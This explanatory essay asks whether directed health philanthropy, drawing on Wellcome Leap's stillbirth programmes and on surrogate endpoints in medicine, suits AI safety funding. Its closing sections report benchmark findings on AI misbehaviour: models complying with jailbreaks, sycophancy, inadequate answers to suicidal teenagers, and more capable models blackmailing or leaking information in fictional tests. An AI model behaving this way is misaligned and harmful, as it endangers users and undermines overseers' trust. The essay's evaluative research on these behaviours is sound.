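# Why health-outcome philanthropy may transfer poorly to directed AI safety funding

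## What is a directed health programme, and why might its methods not suit AI safety?

Health-outcome philanthropy is charitable giving that aims to change a measured health result, such as the number of babies who die before birth or the share of patients who recover from depression. Medical research charities have usually invited proposals from scientists and funded the best ones. Some now also run directed programmes, in which the funder sets the goal, fixes a term of a few years and actively manages the research, moving money towards what works and stopping what fails.

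It is much less clear whether the same method would suit AI safety research, which aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. A health programme can count deaths, but AI safety researchers disagree about their measures, the systems they study change within months, and private companies hold the most capable ones. However, health research is much messier than this comparison implies, and some experiments on AI are far cheaper and quicker than any trial on patients.

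### The parts of an ARPA-style programme

The model for these programmes is DARPA, the US military's research agency (originally ARPA, hence "ARPA-style"), which President Eisenhower set up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Wellcome Leap, a US non-profit that the British health charity the Wellcome Trust founded in 2020, calls itself a global ARPA for health. Regina Dugan and Kaigham Gabriel, who ran DARPA under President Obama and went on to lead Leap, describe the method in *Changing the Business of Breakthroughs* (2022), an essay for the journal Issues in Science and Technology. The essay is advocacy. It credits DARPA with the internet, stealth technology and an early bet on mRNA vaccines, but doesn't estimate what ordinary grants would have produced with the same money, so it is more useful as a description of the method than as evidence for it.

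A directed health programme starts from a goal that is ambitious but testable, so that people can tell at the end whether the programme failed. For example, a Wellcome Leap programme spent 30 months and $40 million in research funding on whether quantum computers could help with biology problems that ordinary computers can't solve. It set two prizes in advance: $5 million for beating the best conventional methods, and $2 million for each team that ran its application on a quantum machine above a stated size and had a clear path to a later advantage. In April, Wellcome Leap (2026) announced one winner, of the smaller prize, which is a modest but clear result.

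A programme director (DARPA's term is programme manager) designs the programme, picks the teams and can redirect or stop them. Most research funders ask a panel of scientists to rank proposals and then work down the list. Leap's directors instead ask whether each proposal would contribute to the goal. Dugan and Gabriel argue that panels seeking consensus tend to favour safe ideas, while one person with a worked-out view can back an unproven one. This approach depends heavily on that person having chosen the right goal. The director does not judge entirely alone, though. Wellcome Leap's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), written for applicants to its work on antibiotic resistance, describes internal and external reviewers, with oversight from the chief executive.

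The teams come from universities, companies and non-profits, and they work under contracts. Unlike a grant, which largely leaves researchers to carry out what they proposed, a contract lets the funder change the tasks partway through. Wellcome Leap says it uses contracts for this reason, since milestones shift, some teams leave and new ones join. Leap also asks institutions to sign a master agreement before it offers any funding, so that a team can start work within 100 days of a programme's announcement.

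A directed programme has a short, fixed term, which is three to five years at DARPA and three at Leap. Dugan and Gabriel point out that two weeks without progress use up 1% of a three-year programme, and they think this pressure makes people drop routes that would lead only to modest gains.

Go/no-go milestones link the other parts of a directed programme. A go/no-go milestone is a result, agreed in advance, that decides whether a project's funding continues. Dugan and Gabriel describe the practice without using the term. The funder and team agree to try something in year one. If it works, the funder pays for years two and three, and if it doesn't, they part on good terms. A funder who can stop after a year can afford to accept doubtful proposals, because a mistake costs one year of funding instead of three. This assumes that somebody can tell after a year whether the project is working,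 which isn't possible in every field.

Even the Wellcome Trust uses the method sparingly. When it added $335 million to Leap's original $300 million in 2022, its then director, Jeremy Farrar, said in Wellcome Leap's announcement that he expected about 5% of future funding to go to Leap, complementing the Trust's support for long-term basic science.

### In Utero

Wellcome Leap opened In Utero, a $50 million programme on stillbirth, in 2022. The World Health Organization defines stillbirth as a baby's death after 28 weeks of pregnancy but before or during birth, and roughly two million babies die this way each year. The programme's founding document, *In Utero* (Wellcome Leap, 2022), attributed slow progress largely to poor measurement. Doctors could not explain between a quarter and a half of stillbirths, and the usual ultrasound checks, often weeks or months apart, predicted stillbirth poorly.

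The goal was to create the capacity to "measure, model and predict gestational development" (how a pregnancy and the baby progress) accurately enough to halve stillbirth rates, without increasing the number of births that doctors start early. The last condition is clever because delivering a baby removes its risk of stillbirth, so a programme that aimed only to reduce stillbirths could succeed by inducing labour in everybody. Leap's call for proposals cited an estimate that, under a policy of offering delivery at 39 weeks, more than a thousand women undergo induction or caesarean section for each stillbirth prevented. It also warned that early birth may harm children in the long run.

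The same sentence is usually shortened to "halving stillbirths", which overstates the commitment. In it, the programme promises tools good enough to halve the rate, but not that the rate will fall within its three years (with an optional fourth).

Sarah Stock, a professor and consultant in maternal and fetal health, directed the programme. Applicants had until 30 June 2022 to send an abstract, got feedback on 15 July, sent full proposals by 15 August and were due an answer on 14 September. Wellcome Leap's *In Utero* page lists nineteen lead researchers, a couple of them from companies and the rest from institutions including Makerere University in Uganda and the University of British Columbia. The call divided the work into four strands: new measurements and blood markers, ways of collecting data from large numbers of pregnancies, predictive models that the teams would rerun every six to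 nine months, and cheap devices that people without specialist training could use.

Two of the results have become the most widely known. At Cambridge, a team under Gordon Smith found substances in the mother's blood that may give early warning of three conditions linked to stillbirth: pre-eclampsia (a dangerous disorder of blood pressure in pregnancy), gestational diabetes, and fetal growth restriction, in which the baby grows too slowly. In September 2025 Wellcome Leap announced evidence that a blood test could predict such conditions with more than 80% accuracy as early as 12 weeks. The announcement did not define accuracy, and the definition matters a lot for an uncommon condition. Pre-eclampsia affects around 1 in 20 pregnancies, according to Cambridge University Hospitals' *Pregnancy study finds ‘red flag’ that could lead to test for pre-eclampsia*. A test that declared every woman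 healthy would therefore be right about 95% of the time while missing every case. We can't judge the Cambridge markers without knowing how many of the affected women they identify and how many healthy women they wrongly flag.

The hospital's notice concerns one protein, isthmin-2, and the science behind it is easier to inspect. *Isthmin-2 is essential for extravillous trophoblast invasion* reports that, among 2,904 proteins in blood taken at about 12 weeks of pregnancy, a low level of isthmin-2 was the strongest signal of pre-eclampsia or growth restriction, and that the link held up in two other groups of women. It is unclear whether In Utero paid for any of the study, so the study supports the general approach and perhaps nothing more.

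Researchers at Edinburgh photographed the back of the eye, where small blood vessels are directly visible. *Retinal and Choroidal Metrics Are Dynamic Markers of the Maternal Vascular Response* (Hunt, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the work. Its last author, Rebecca Reynolds, is one of the nineteen In Utero leaders. The researchers enrolled 251 pregnant women and imaged 183 of them twice, the second time at around 36 weeks. They compared 143 women whose pregnancies showed no sign of placental trouble with 10 who developed pre-eclampsia. In the women who developed pre-eclampsia, the small arteries of the retina narrowed and thinned out more steeply during pregnancy. This is interesting, but ten women is very few, and a change found by comparing an early scan with one at 36 weeks leaves little time to act.

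In January 2026 Wellcome Leap (2026) announced a partnership with Medicines360, a non-profit that develops women's health products, to turn both discoveries into tests for clinics. Medicines360 (2026) had acquired the worldwide licences. MedCity News reported that Medicines360 would start a clinical trial in the summer, following first-time mothers through all three trimesters, and would aim first at Britain and the United States. No regulator had approved either technology when the licences changed hands, according to Cambridge's MRC Biostatistics Unit.

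Other In Utero products are at a similar or earlier stage. Software called SADIE estimates from ordinary ultrasound, in under 30 seconds, whether a baby is getting enough oxygen. Its research project has ended, and the team is raising money to validate it and begin clinical trials, according to the Rosalind Franklin Institute's *Smarter Ultrasound, Safer Births*. A wearable tracker of the baby's movements also appeared at Leap's showcase in January 2026. According to Wellcome Leap's *emerging breakthroughs* page, it offers "reassurance now" and a warning of distress only "in the future".

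Neither Leap nor its partners nor the university teams have reported a fall in stillbirths, and the programme's design made one nearly impossible to show. The 2022 call stated that trials of new measures and risk models would need tens of thousands of women, and that studies of that size were not expected within In Utero. It asked for feasibility studies in 40 to 1,000 women, and it let early work use stand-ins for stillbirth, such as growth restriction or a newborn's poor condition at birth. In the United States a little more than one birth in 150 is a stillbirth, so a study of 1,000 ordinary pregnancies would contain about seven. Halving the rate would leave three or four, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

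Size is only part of the difficulty, because a warning saves a baby only if someone can act on it effectively. According to the call, mothers often notice that a baby is moving less in the week before it dies, but using those reports to trigger closer monitoring or earlier delivery had not reduced stillbirths. Sands, a British stillbirth charity of which Stock is a trustee, is enthusiastic about In Utero but calls proof that the tools work "just the first step".

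### Uzima

The next step is Uzima, which the Gates Foundation and Wellcome Leap announced on 12 October 2026. The name is Swahili for life and well-being. Each funder is contributing $50 million over the first three years. Uzima will draw on In Utero's technologies and on tools from the Gates Foundation's maternal health work, including AI-assisted ultrasound, sensors for use during labour and software that helps health workers read warning signs. The partners expect to choose a first package of tools by early 2027 and to name a first country, probably in sub-Saharan Africa, in the coming months. After three years they plan to expand whatever has worked best.

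Sassmannshausen (2026), in *New $100 Million Initiative To Halve Stillbirth Deaths*, reported the aim as halving stillbirths worldwide over ten years. The funders describe a narrower aim, which is to show that stillbirth rates can fall by half over a decade across selected countries and to use that as a blueprint elsewhere. Even that will take more than the current $100 million, which Anita Zaidi of the Gates Foundation said at the launch would not be enough to scale up the tools.

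Uzima will therefore test the question that In Utero left open. If the ten years run to plan, the answer will come around 2036, about fourteen years after Leap first asked for proposals. But the test needs details missing from the announcement: which countries will take part, the starting rate from which to measure the halving, and a way to separate the effect of the tools from other changes in health systems over ten years. These may well come later, since countries are to help shape the programme.

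### Four claimed differences

Some AI safety researchers test whether AI models have dangerous abilities, or try to get around their safeguards with prompts. Others look inside a model to explain its behaviour, or design training and monitoring to keep that behaviour within set limits. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. Companies build nearly all frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and typically let outsiders send requests and read the replies but not see the weights. Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download, run and inspect.

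The case against using Leap's method in AI safety rests on four claims. None is obviously false, but In Utero already gives reasons to doubt that any of them is as simple as it sounds.

One argument that health methods may not suit AI safety is that health programmes have measurable endpoints, while AI safety has none that people accept. A registry can count stillbirths, but In Utero's studies were too small for its teams to judge their tools that way. The teams instead used quicker signs that they expected to track the outcome that mattered, as AI safety researchers do. The comparison therefore depends more on how good those signs are in each field.

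The claim about stable targets looks stronger. Human pregnancy works the same way at the end of a three-year programme as at the start, while a safety method that researchers tune on one AI model may fail on its successor a few months later. However, the pace of AI also means that experiments can be quick. The Edinburgh team took from April 2023 to November 2024 to enrol its 251 women, whereas a researcher with access to a model can test it on thousands of questions in an afternoon.

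Research infrastructure also differs. The Edinburgh researchers recruited at a public hospital and took birth outcomes from its health records, with the approval of an ethics committee. No equivalent institution gives independent researchers access to frontier models, whose owners decide who may study them and how. Access to health data is restricted too, and Leap's call required applicants to show how data and samples could move between teams within privacy and governance rules. Anyone may experiment on an open-weight model without asking permission, whereas obstetric researchers need approval to experiment on patients.

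Finally, directed health programmes can draw on agreed criteria of success. Hunt and colleagues took their definition of pre-eclampsia from an international medical society and used a published consensus definition for growth restriction. Any test that comes out of the work will also have to satisfy a regulator before it goes on general sale. AI safety has fewer settled definitions to borrow, and people in the field disagree about which harms matter most. It is hard to tell from this contrast alone how much of the difference will last and how much is due to the field's youth. Medicine had to build its definitions too, and In Utero still had to align definitions across its teams.

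All four claims need a caveat because the directed AI safety programmes with the fullest public record are the work of government agencies, not charities. Their record is good evidence about the method of setting fixed goals and deadlines, using contracts, and keeping or cutting teams based on results. It is weaker evidence about philanthropies. Dugan and Gabriel claim that a private foundation can move faster than a government and fund work across borders without having to consider elections. But a foundation lacks a government's power to compel a company to give it access.

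## How does a health programme know that it has worked?

A health programme has worked if fewer people die, or more recover, than would have without it. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the programme, so they estimate it, and the method they trust most is the randomised trial.

Before a trial starts, the researchers choose an endpoint, the result they will record for every participant. A clinical endpoint matters to patients in itself, such as death, stillbirth or recovery. A surrogate endpoint, such as a blood marker, is quicker to measure, and researchers use it in place of a clinical endpoint that they think it predicts. CISMeF's *Surrogate Endpoint*, an entry in a French catalogue of medical terms, gives the definition used by American health agencies, that a surrogate substitutes for a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". Blood pressure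 is a familiar surrogate. Most people can't feel that theirs is high, and doctors treat high blood pressure mainly because it leads to strokes and heart disease.

### How a randomised trial reaches a verdict

The researchers randomly assign people to a treatment group or a comparison group. Age, income, earlier illnesses and everything else that might affect the result, including things nobody recorded, then spread roughly evenly across the two groups. At the end they count the endpoint in each group and calculate how often chance would produce a gap at least that large if the treatment did nothing. If that probability is below a threshold set in advance, usually 5%, they conclude that the treatment had an effect.

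Researchers running a trial also have to name their main endpoint in advance. A team that tests twenty unrelated outcomes, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect from a useless treatment.

The comparison group matters a lot for stillbirth because the rate is falling anyway. According to UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, it fell worldwide from 21.3 per 1,000 births in 2000 to 13.9 in 2021. At that pace it would drop about 18% in a decade without any new programme, so anyone who only compared a country's rate before and after a programme would credit the programme with the whole fall.

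### How many pregnancies a stillbirth trial needs

The size of a trial depends on how rare the endpoint is and how large a change the researchers want to detect. UNICEF's *Standing Up for Stillbirth* (2025) put the 2023 global stillbirth rate at about 14 per 1,000 births. That is still the latest UN estimate, since the data in Our World in Data's *Stillbirth rate* (2026), updated in June, end in 2023.

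Suppose that a new package of tests and care halves the rate, from 14 to 7 per 1,000. The researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that isn't there (5% significance) and want a 90% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (90% power). The number of pregnancies they need in each group is

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the rate in the comparison group (0.014) and p₂ the rate in the treated group (0.007). The numbers 1.96 and 1.28 come from the bell curve that describes chance variation, and correspond to 5% significance and 90% power. The square bracket represents the amount of chance variation in the two groups, and the divisor is the square of the gap between them. With these figures, n = 10.5 × 0.02076 ÷ 0.000049, or about 4,450.

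The trial would therefore need about 8,900 women. The researchers would expect 62 stillbirths in the comparison group and 31 in the treated group, so the result would depend on fewer than a hundred deaths.

Halving the rate is an optimistic assumption. If the package cut stillbirths by a fifth, which would still be a major achievement, the same formula gives about 33,300 pregnancies per group. A trial also needs more women where stillbirths are rarer. UNICEF put the 2021 rate in high-income countries at 2.8 per 1,000, and detecting a halving there would take about 22,500 women per group. In sub-Saharan Africa, where the rate was 21.1, it would take about 2,900.

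These figures assume that researchers can assign each woman separately, which is often impractical. A midwife trained to use a new monitoring tool can't easily ignore that training when she treats women in the control group, so researchers often randomise whole clinics instead. Women at the same clinic share staff, equipment and local conditions, so their outcomes are more alike and each extra woman adds less information. The standard correction multiplies the size of the trial by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of women per clinic and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. With 500 women per clinic and a ρ of only 0.001 (both illustrative), the number needed rises by half, to about 6,700 women per group.

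Even the count of stillbirths is uncertain. A third of countries don't produce good data on them, according to UNICEF, and the UN fills the gaps with a statistical model. The total also depends on the definition. Rediff (2026) reported on a study which found that counting only late stillbirths could miss nearly two-fifths of all stillbirths. In household surveys, mothers and interviewers sometimes record a baby who died just after birth as a stillbirth, or the reverse. Saverio Bellizzi and colleagues, in *Trends of stillbirth, early neonatal and perinatal mortality rates and sociodemographic differentials* (2026), had to adjust for this across 93 surveys covering about a million pregnancies.

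A trial can avoid most of these problems, because its staff can agree on one definition and follow every pregnancy themselves. They can also count stillbirths together with deaths in the first week of life, so that a treatment doesn't look successful just because it delays a death by a day. But a national programme such as Uzima has to rely much more on a country's own records, and some of the countries with the most stillbirths keep the worst records.

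### Why programmes use surrogates

A trial of nearly 9,000 women is expensive and slow, and In Utero's studies were much smaller. A trial needs far fewer people if it tracks a marker that researchers can measure in every participant. If a treatment shifts a blood marker by half of its standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ from one another), the equivalent formula, n = 2 × 10.5 ÷ 0.5², gives 84 women per group instead of 4,450.

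*Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs* (2026) points out that only a fraction of people with an acute infection such as COVID-19 die or become severely ill, while chronic infections such as HIV take years to do their damage. Instead of waiting for these outcomes, researchers can measure the amount of virus in every participant's blood and repeat the measurement within weeks.

Regulators accept surrogate endpoints under certain conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants full approval based on a surrogate that is known to predict clinical benefit. For serious conditions, it also offers accelerated approval, which requires only that the surrogate be reasonably likely to predict benefit. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (Chen, Hutchison and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of the 55 novel drugs approved in 2023 received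 accelerated approval. It also describes early failures of this approach, in which several approved drugs improved a marker without helping patients.

### CAST: the marker improved and more patients died

Some of those drugs were treatments for irregular heartbeats. People who have survived a heart attack often have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as flecainide and encainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to hope they would also prevent deaths.

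The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to find out. According to the review *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, its investigators assigned 1,498 patients to flecainide, encainide or a placebo. All the patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and most had hearts that pumped less strongly than normal. Before assigning anyone, the investigators tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats a drug suppressed, so everyone in the main comparison had already improved on the surrogate measure.

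In 1989 an interim analysis found more deaths among patients on the two drugs, and the investigators stopped giving the drugs. Debra Echt and colleagues published the full results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, ended early in 1992 for a similar reason, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. Flecainide had been on the American market since 1985.

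CAST reached this conclusion with only 89 deaths, almost the same number as in the stillbirth calculation. It could be much smaller than a stillbirth trial because its patients died far more often than babies do before birth.

Some cardiologists think that medicine has since applied the lesson too broadly. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) argues that guidelines extended the ban to many heart conditions that CAST never studied. Most of the trial's patients had recently had heart attacks, and few had received the procedures that now commonly reopen blocked arteries. This is a reasonable objection to how widely flecainide is restricted today, but suppressing extra beats still failed as a surrogate, because the drugs did suppress them in the patients they went on to harm.

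### Viral load in HIV: a surrogate that held up

After failures like this, researchers developed stricter ways to check a surrogate. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (2025) describes a widely used framework with three levels of evidence. The weakest is a plausible biological reason for the marker to be linked to the outcome. The second is evidence that patients with better marker readings have better outcomes. The strongest is evidence across randomised trials that treatments which improve the marker more also improve the outcome more.

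Extra heartbeats were a biologically plausible measure and predicted outcomes, but they proved unreliable when researchers tested treatments. HIV researchers had a similar disappointment with CD4 cells, the white blood cells that the virus destroys. A low CD4 count predicts illness and death well. But *Surrogate endpoints*, a paper from the early 1990s, described a large placebo-controlled trial of the drug zidovudine in people without symptoms. The drug changed their CD4 counts but not the rate at which they became ill or died.

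Viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in the blood, was a better measure than the CD4 count. The biology is more direct, since the virus causes the disease. Many studies have also followed untreated people to see whether a high viral load goes with a greater risk of AIDS and death, and *Clinical Prognostic Value of RNA Viral Load and CD4 Cell Counts* reviews those published up to 2008. But there was the same kind of evidence for CD4 counts, so researchers still needed to study what happened when drugs lowered the viral load.

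Earlier HIV trials had recorded both viral load and clinical outcomes. The FDA's 2002 guidance on HIV drugs describes how companies, academics and government scientists jointly analysed data on more than 5,000 patients from several randomised trials. Patients whose viral load fell in the first 24 weeks of treatment were less likely to progress to AIDS or death. This held across different starting CD4 counts, starting viral loads and drug combinations, and whether or not patients had taken HIV drugs before.

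This analysis compared patients within trials, which is weaker evidence than showing that the drugs with the larger effect on the virus also had the larger effect on survival. But the case also rested on a steep drop in AIDS deaths in rich countries from 1996, as patients began taking drug combinations that suppressed the virus much more thoroughly than earlier treatments had.

Viral load is now the usual main measure in HIV drug trials. Most trials that companies run to win approval measure the share of patients with fewer than 50 copies of the virus per millilitre of blood, according to *Resistance Analyses of Integrase Strand Transfer Inhibitors within Phase 3 Clinical Trials*. Developers can therefore compare new drugs without waiting for patients to fall ill.

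### Amyloid in Alzheimer's disease: a surrogate in dispute

In people with Alzheimer's disease, a protein called amyloid builds up in plaques in the brain, and many researchers think it sets off the damage. Several antibody drugs clear the plaques, which doctors can see on brain scans. In 2021 the FDA gave one of them, aducanumab, accelerated approval because it reduced plaque, although only one of its two main trials had found a clinical benefit. Its maker later withdrew it. In January 2023 a second antibody, lecanemab, also received accelerated approval because it reduced plaque. It received full approval that July, after a larger trial found that it slowed patients' decline. A third, donanemab, received full approval in 2024.

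Chen and colleagues argue that plaque reduction is a sound surrogate. Several of them work for Biogen, which developed aducanumab and shares lecanemab with Eisai. They point out that Alzheimer's trials need a surrogate because plaque builds up for decades before symptoms appear, and because the scales that measure symptoms depend partly on the judgement of the clinician and the patient's carer.

Ren, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs*, tested the claim at the strongest level of evidence. (One of them works for Roche, which developed antibodies of this kind.) They took 23 randomised trials of seven antibodies and fitted a straight line:

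effect on symptoms = intercept + slope × effect on amyloid

If amyloid were a perfect surrogate, the intercept would be zero, so a drug with no effect on amyloid would have no effect on symptoms. The slope would differ from zero, and every trial would fall exactly on the line. Across all the drugs, amyloid came fairly close when symptoms were measured on a dementia scale called CDR-SB. The intercept was −0.03, the slope was 1.41 (plausible range 0.60 to 2.21), and the trials fell close to the line.

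The results were weaker when Ren and colleagues looked more closely. For lecanemab alone, the plausible range for the slope ran from −1.48 to 5.54, so it was unclear whether removing more amyloid helped, did nothing or did harm. They could narrow that range only by assuming that the drugs behave somewhat alike. The link was also weak on a second symptom scale and absent on a third, possibly because fewer trials had reported those scales. This is decent evidence for antibodies as a class, but regulators have to decide on each drug separately.

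In April 2026 researchers led by Francesco Nonino published a much more negative review for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* summarises 17 trials, all funded by the drugs' makers, with 20,342 participants in total. After 18 months the antibodies had probably made little or no difference to memory and thinking. About 119 in every 1,000 people on the drugs developed brain swelling, compared with 12 on placebo. The reviewers concluded that removing amyloid doesn't seem to have a meaningful clinical benefit, and that research should turn to other mechanisms.

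Several Alzheimer's researchers objected strongly in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane review of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's Disease*. Bart De Strooper of the UK Dementia Research Institute said that mixing failed drugs with the newer ones "turns therapeutic progress into statistical noise". His objection to the mixture has some merit, since 12 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had missed their main endpoints, three tested aducanumab, and only two tested drugs now in use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). John Hardy, who has consulted for the companies that sell lecanemab and donanemab, added that the successful drugs remove amyloid, unlike the unsuccessful ones.

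*Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer’s Disease* (2026) notes that gantenerumab cleared a lot of plaque without a clear benefit to patients. Chen and colleagues nevertheless count the gantenerumab trials in amyloid's favour, because the amount of plaque removed and the small clinical effect fit the pattern of the other drugs. They may be right, but their argument would be much stronger if someone had predicted the size of the effect before the trial results came out.

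Part of the disagreement is about how large a benefit has to be, which more trials can't settle even if they measure the benefit more precisely. Amyloid could be a good surrogate for a benefit that is too small to matter. On Ren and colleagues' line, a drug that lowers the amyloid reading on a scan by 0.3 units more than placebo would reduce decline by about 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at University College London who welcomed the Cochrane review, put the benefit in individual trials at about 2% of the range of such scales and doubted that a patient would notice it. Susan Kohlhaas of the charity Alzheimer's Research UK replied that there is no agreed definition of a clinically meaningful effect, and that families value even a few months' delay.

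### What health research can check against

Health researchers can test a surrogate against a final outcome that they can count. Deaths in the heartbeat drug trials showed that suppressing irregular heartbeats was a poor surrogate, and deaths and AIDS diagnoses supported the use of viral load. The amyloid dispute is harder to settle because a dementia scale is less clear-cut than a death, but both sides are arguing over trials that measured how patients were doing as well as how much plaque they had.

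A directed programme benefits from having outcomes that a trial can measure, even if it ends long before anyone can run the trial. Someone else can later use In Utero's predictive tests on 9,000 women, act on the results for half of them, and count the stillbirths. The programme director can also choose markers that earlier trials have checked, where they exist, and a funder can see afterwards which of the projects it funded worked.

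Checking a surrogate measure against the health outcome it stands in for is slow and expensive, and philanthropies rarely pay for all of it. Drug companies funded all 17 trials in the Cochrane review. Even so, a health funder that relies on a surrogate knows what evidence would prove the surrogate wrong. A safety benchmark, a fixed set of tests that scores how safely an AI model behaves, is also a surrogate, and its value depends on whether there is an outcome to compare it with.

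## What could serve as an endpoint in AI safety research?

An endpoint for AI safety research would be a measurement that reliably improves when AI systems do less harm. The harms that worry funders vary a lot. A chatbot might give dangerous advice to a suicidal teenager, or an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself, such as running code) might break into a company's computers. Some funders worry most about people losing control of AI systems altogether, which has never happened, so there are no cases to count.

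In place of the harm itself, researchers can use benchmark scores, failure rates in tests, counts of real incidents or experts' estimates of risk.

### Benchmark scores

Researchers can often score a model on a safety benchmark within hours, and funders can use the scores to compare teams. It is much less clear how the scores relate to harm.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) compared 210 safety benchmarks with the way engineers assess risk, which combines the probability of a failure with the severity of its consequences. Most of the benchmarks measure neither properly. Of the 210, 166 (79%) rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between mild and severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

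Most of the benchmarks (170, or 81%) also test only for known harms, using prompts written in advance, such as known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Another 33 search for new versions of known problems, and only two have a design that could reveal a problem nobody had anticipated. Most benchmarks (143, or 68%) consist of single exchanges, although people often talk to a chatbot at length, and 186 (89%) use fixed data, which may leak into the training data of later models. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative, but these majorities are large enough that some errors wouldn't change the overall pattern.

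Yu and colleagues also show how to estimate harm from a benchmark score. On HarmBench, GPT-4 Turbo complied with 0.6% of jailbreaks that asked for copyrighted material. To estimate the yearly legal cost to a company using the model, they multiplied that rate by the share of real requests that look like jailbreaks (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to legal action (about 0.2%), the number of requests a year (3.6 million) and the average damages (about $31,600). The result is roughly $10,000 a year, though this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Four of the five numbers came from outside the benchmark, so a funder who saw only the 0.6% could not tell whether the harm was trivial or enormous.

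The potential harm from a model can depend more on how many people use it than on its benchmark score. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. They estimated that the potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times as large, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These estimates depend on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such advice, and they don't measure actual injuries.

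Some benchmark scores have simpler faults. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right 52.7% of the time, giving

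F1 = 2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that a method that makes no attempt to tell records apart had a higher F1 score than five of the 21 real models tested. A go/no-go milestone based on F1 could therefore reward a team for a method that doesn't distinguish between records.

Wang and colleagues also ran 18 models through R-Judge and two other agent benchmarks, and the three ranked the models differently. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but the worst score for recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model may have done well partly because it lacked the ability to complete the tasks. The benchmarks measure different behaviour, so they need not agree, but a funder who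 chooses one also chooses which models and methods look safe.

In one reassuring result, Wang and colleagues found that models that scored well on AgentHarm also tended to resist a separate set of jailbreaks (a correlation of 0.72, after allowing for general ability). But this compares one test with another. HIV research compared viral load with illness and death, and no safety benchmark has comparable evidence.

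### Do safety scores just measure capability?

A safety benchmark could also go wrong by measuring how capable a model is in general rather than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to check this across many benchmarks. The researchers scored the capability of 26 chat models by combining twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, weighted to best capture the differences between the models. Then they checked whether the models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to score worse on the safety benchmark.

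| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knows everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
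| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

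Models improve during a directed programme whatever the programme does. If a team moves to a newer model and its TruthfulQA score rises by ten points, the team's own method may have contributed nothing. In that case, philanthropists didn't need to pay for the improvement, even if the newer model really is more truthful. Testing the same model with and without the method would show what the method contributed. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow such a rule voluntarily, since researchers have dropped similar rules before, but a funder could write it into a contract.

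Later studies have mostly tested AI agents, and they usually find a weaker correlation between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models that operate a phone. Their general skill correlated strongly with whether they produced a relevant action at all (0.906), but only weakly with whether that action was safe (0.239). In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a set of scenarios about human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on the harm score, where higher is safer. However, *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable models were generally safer when planning long tasks on a computer.

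The results may differ partly because Ren and colleagues' highest correlations came from tests of knowledge, while the newer studies mostly test what a model chooses to do. The results also depend on which models are tested. Among 21 models, Wang and colleagues found that the more capable ones were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety), but the correlation shrank to −0.16 when they extended the sample to 40 models. Their study had only one run per model, and they describe it as exploratory.

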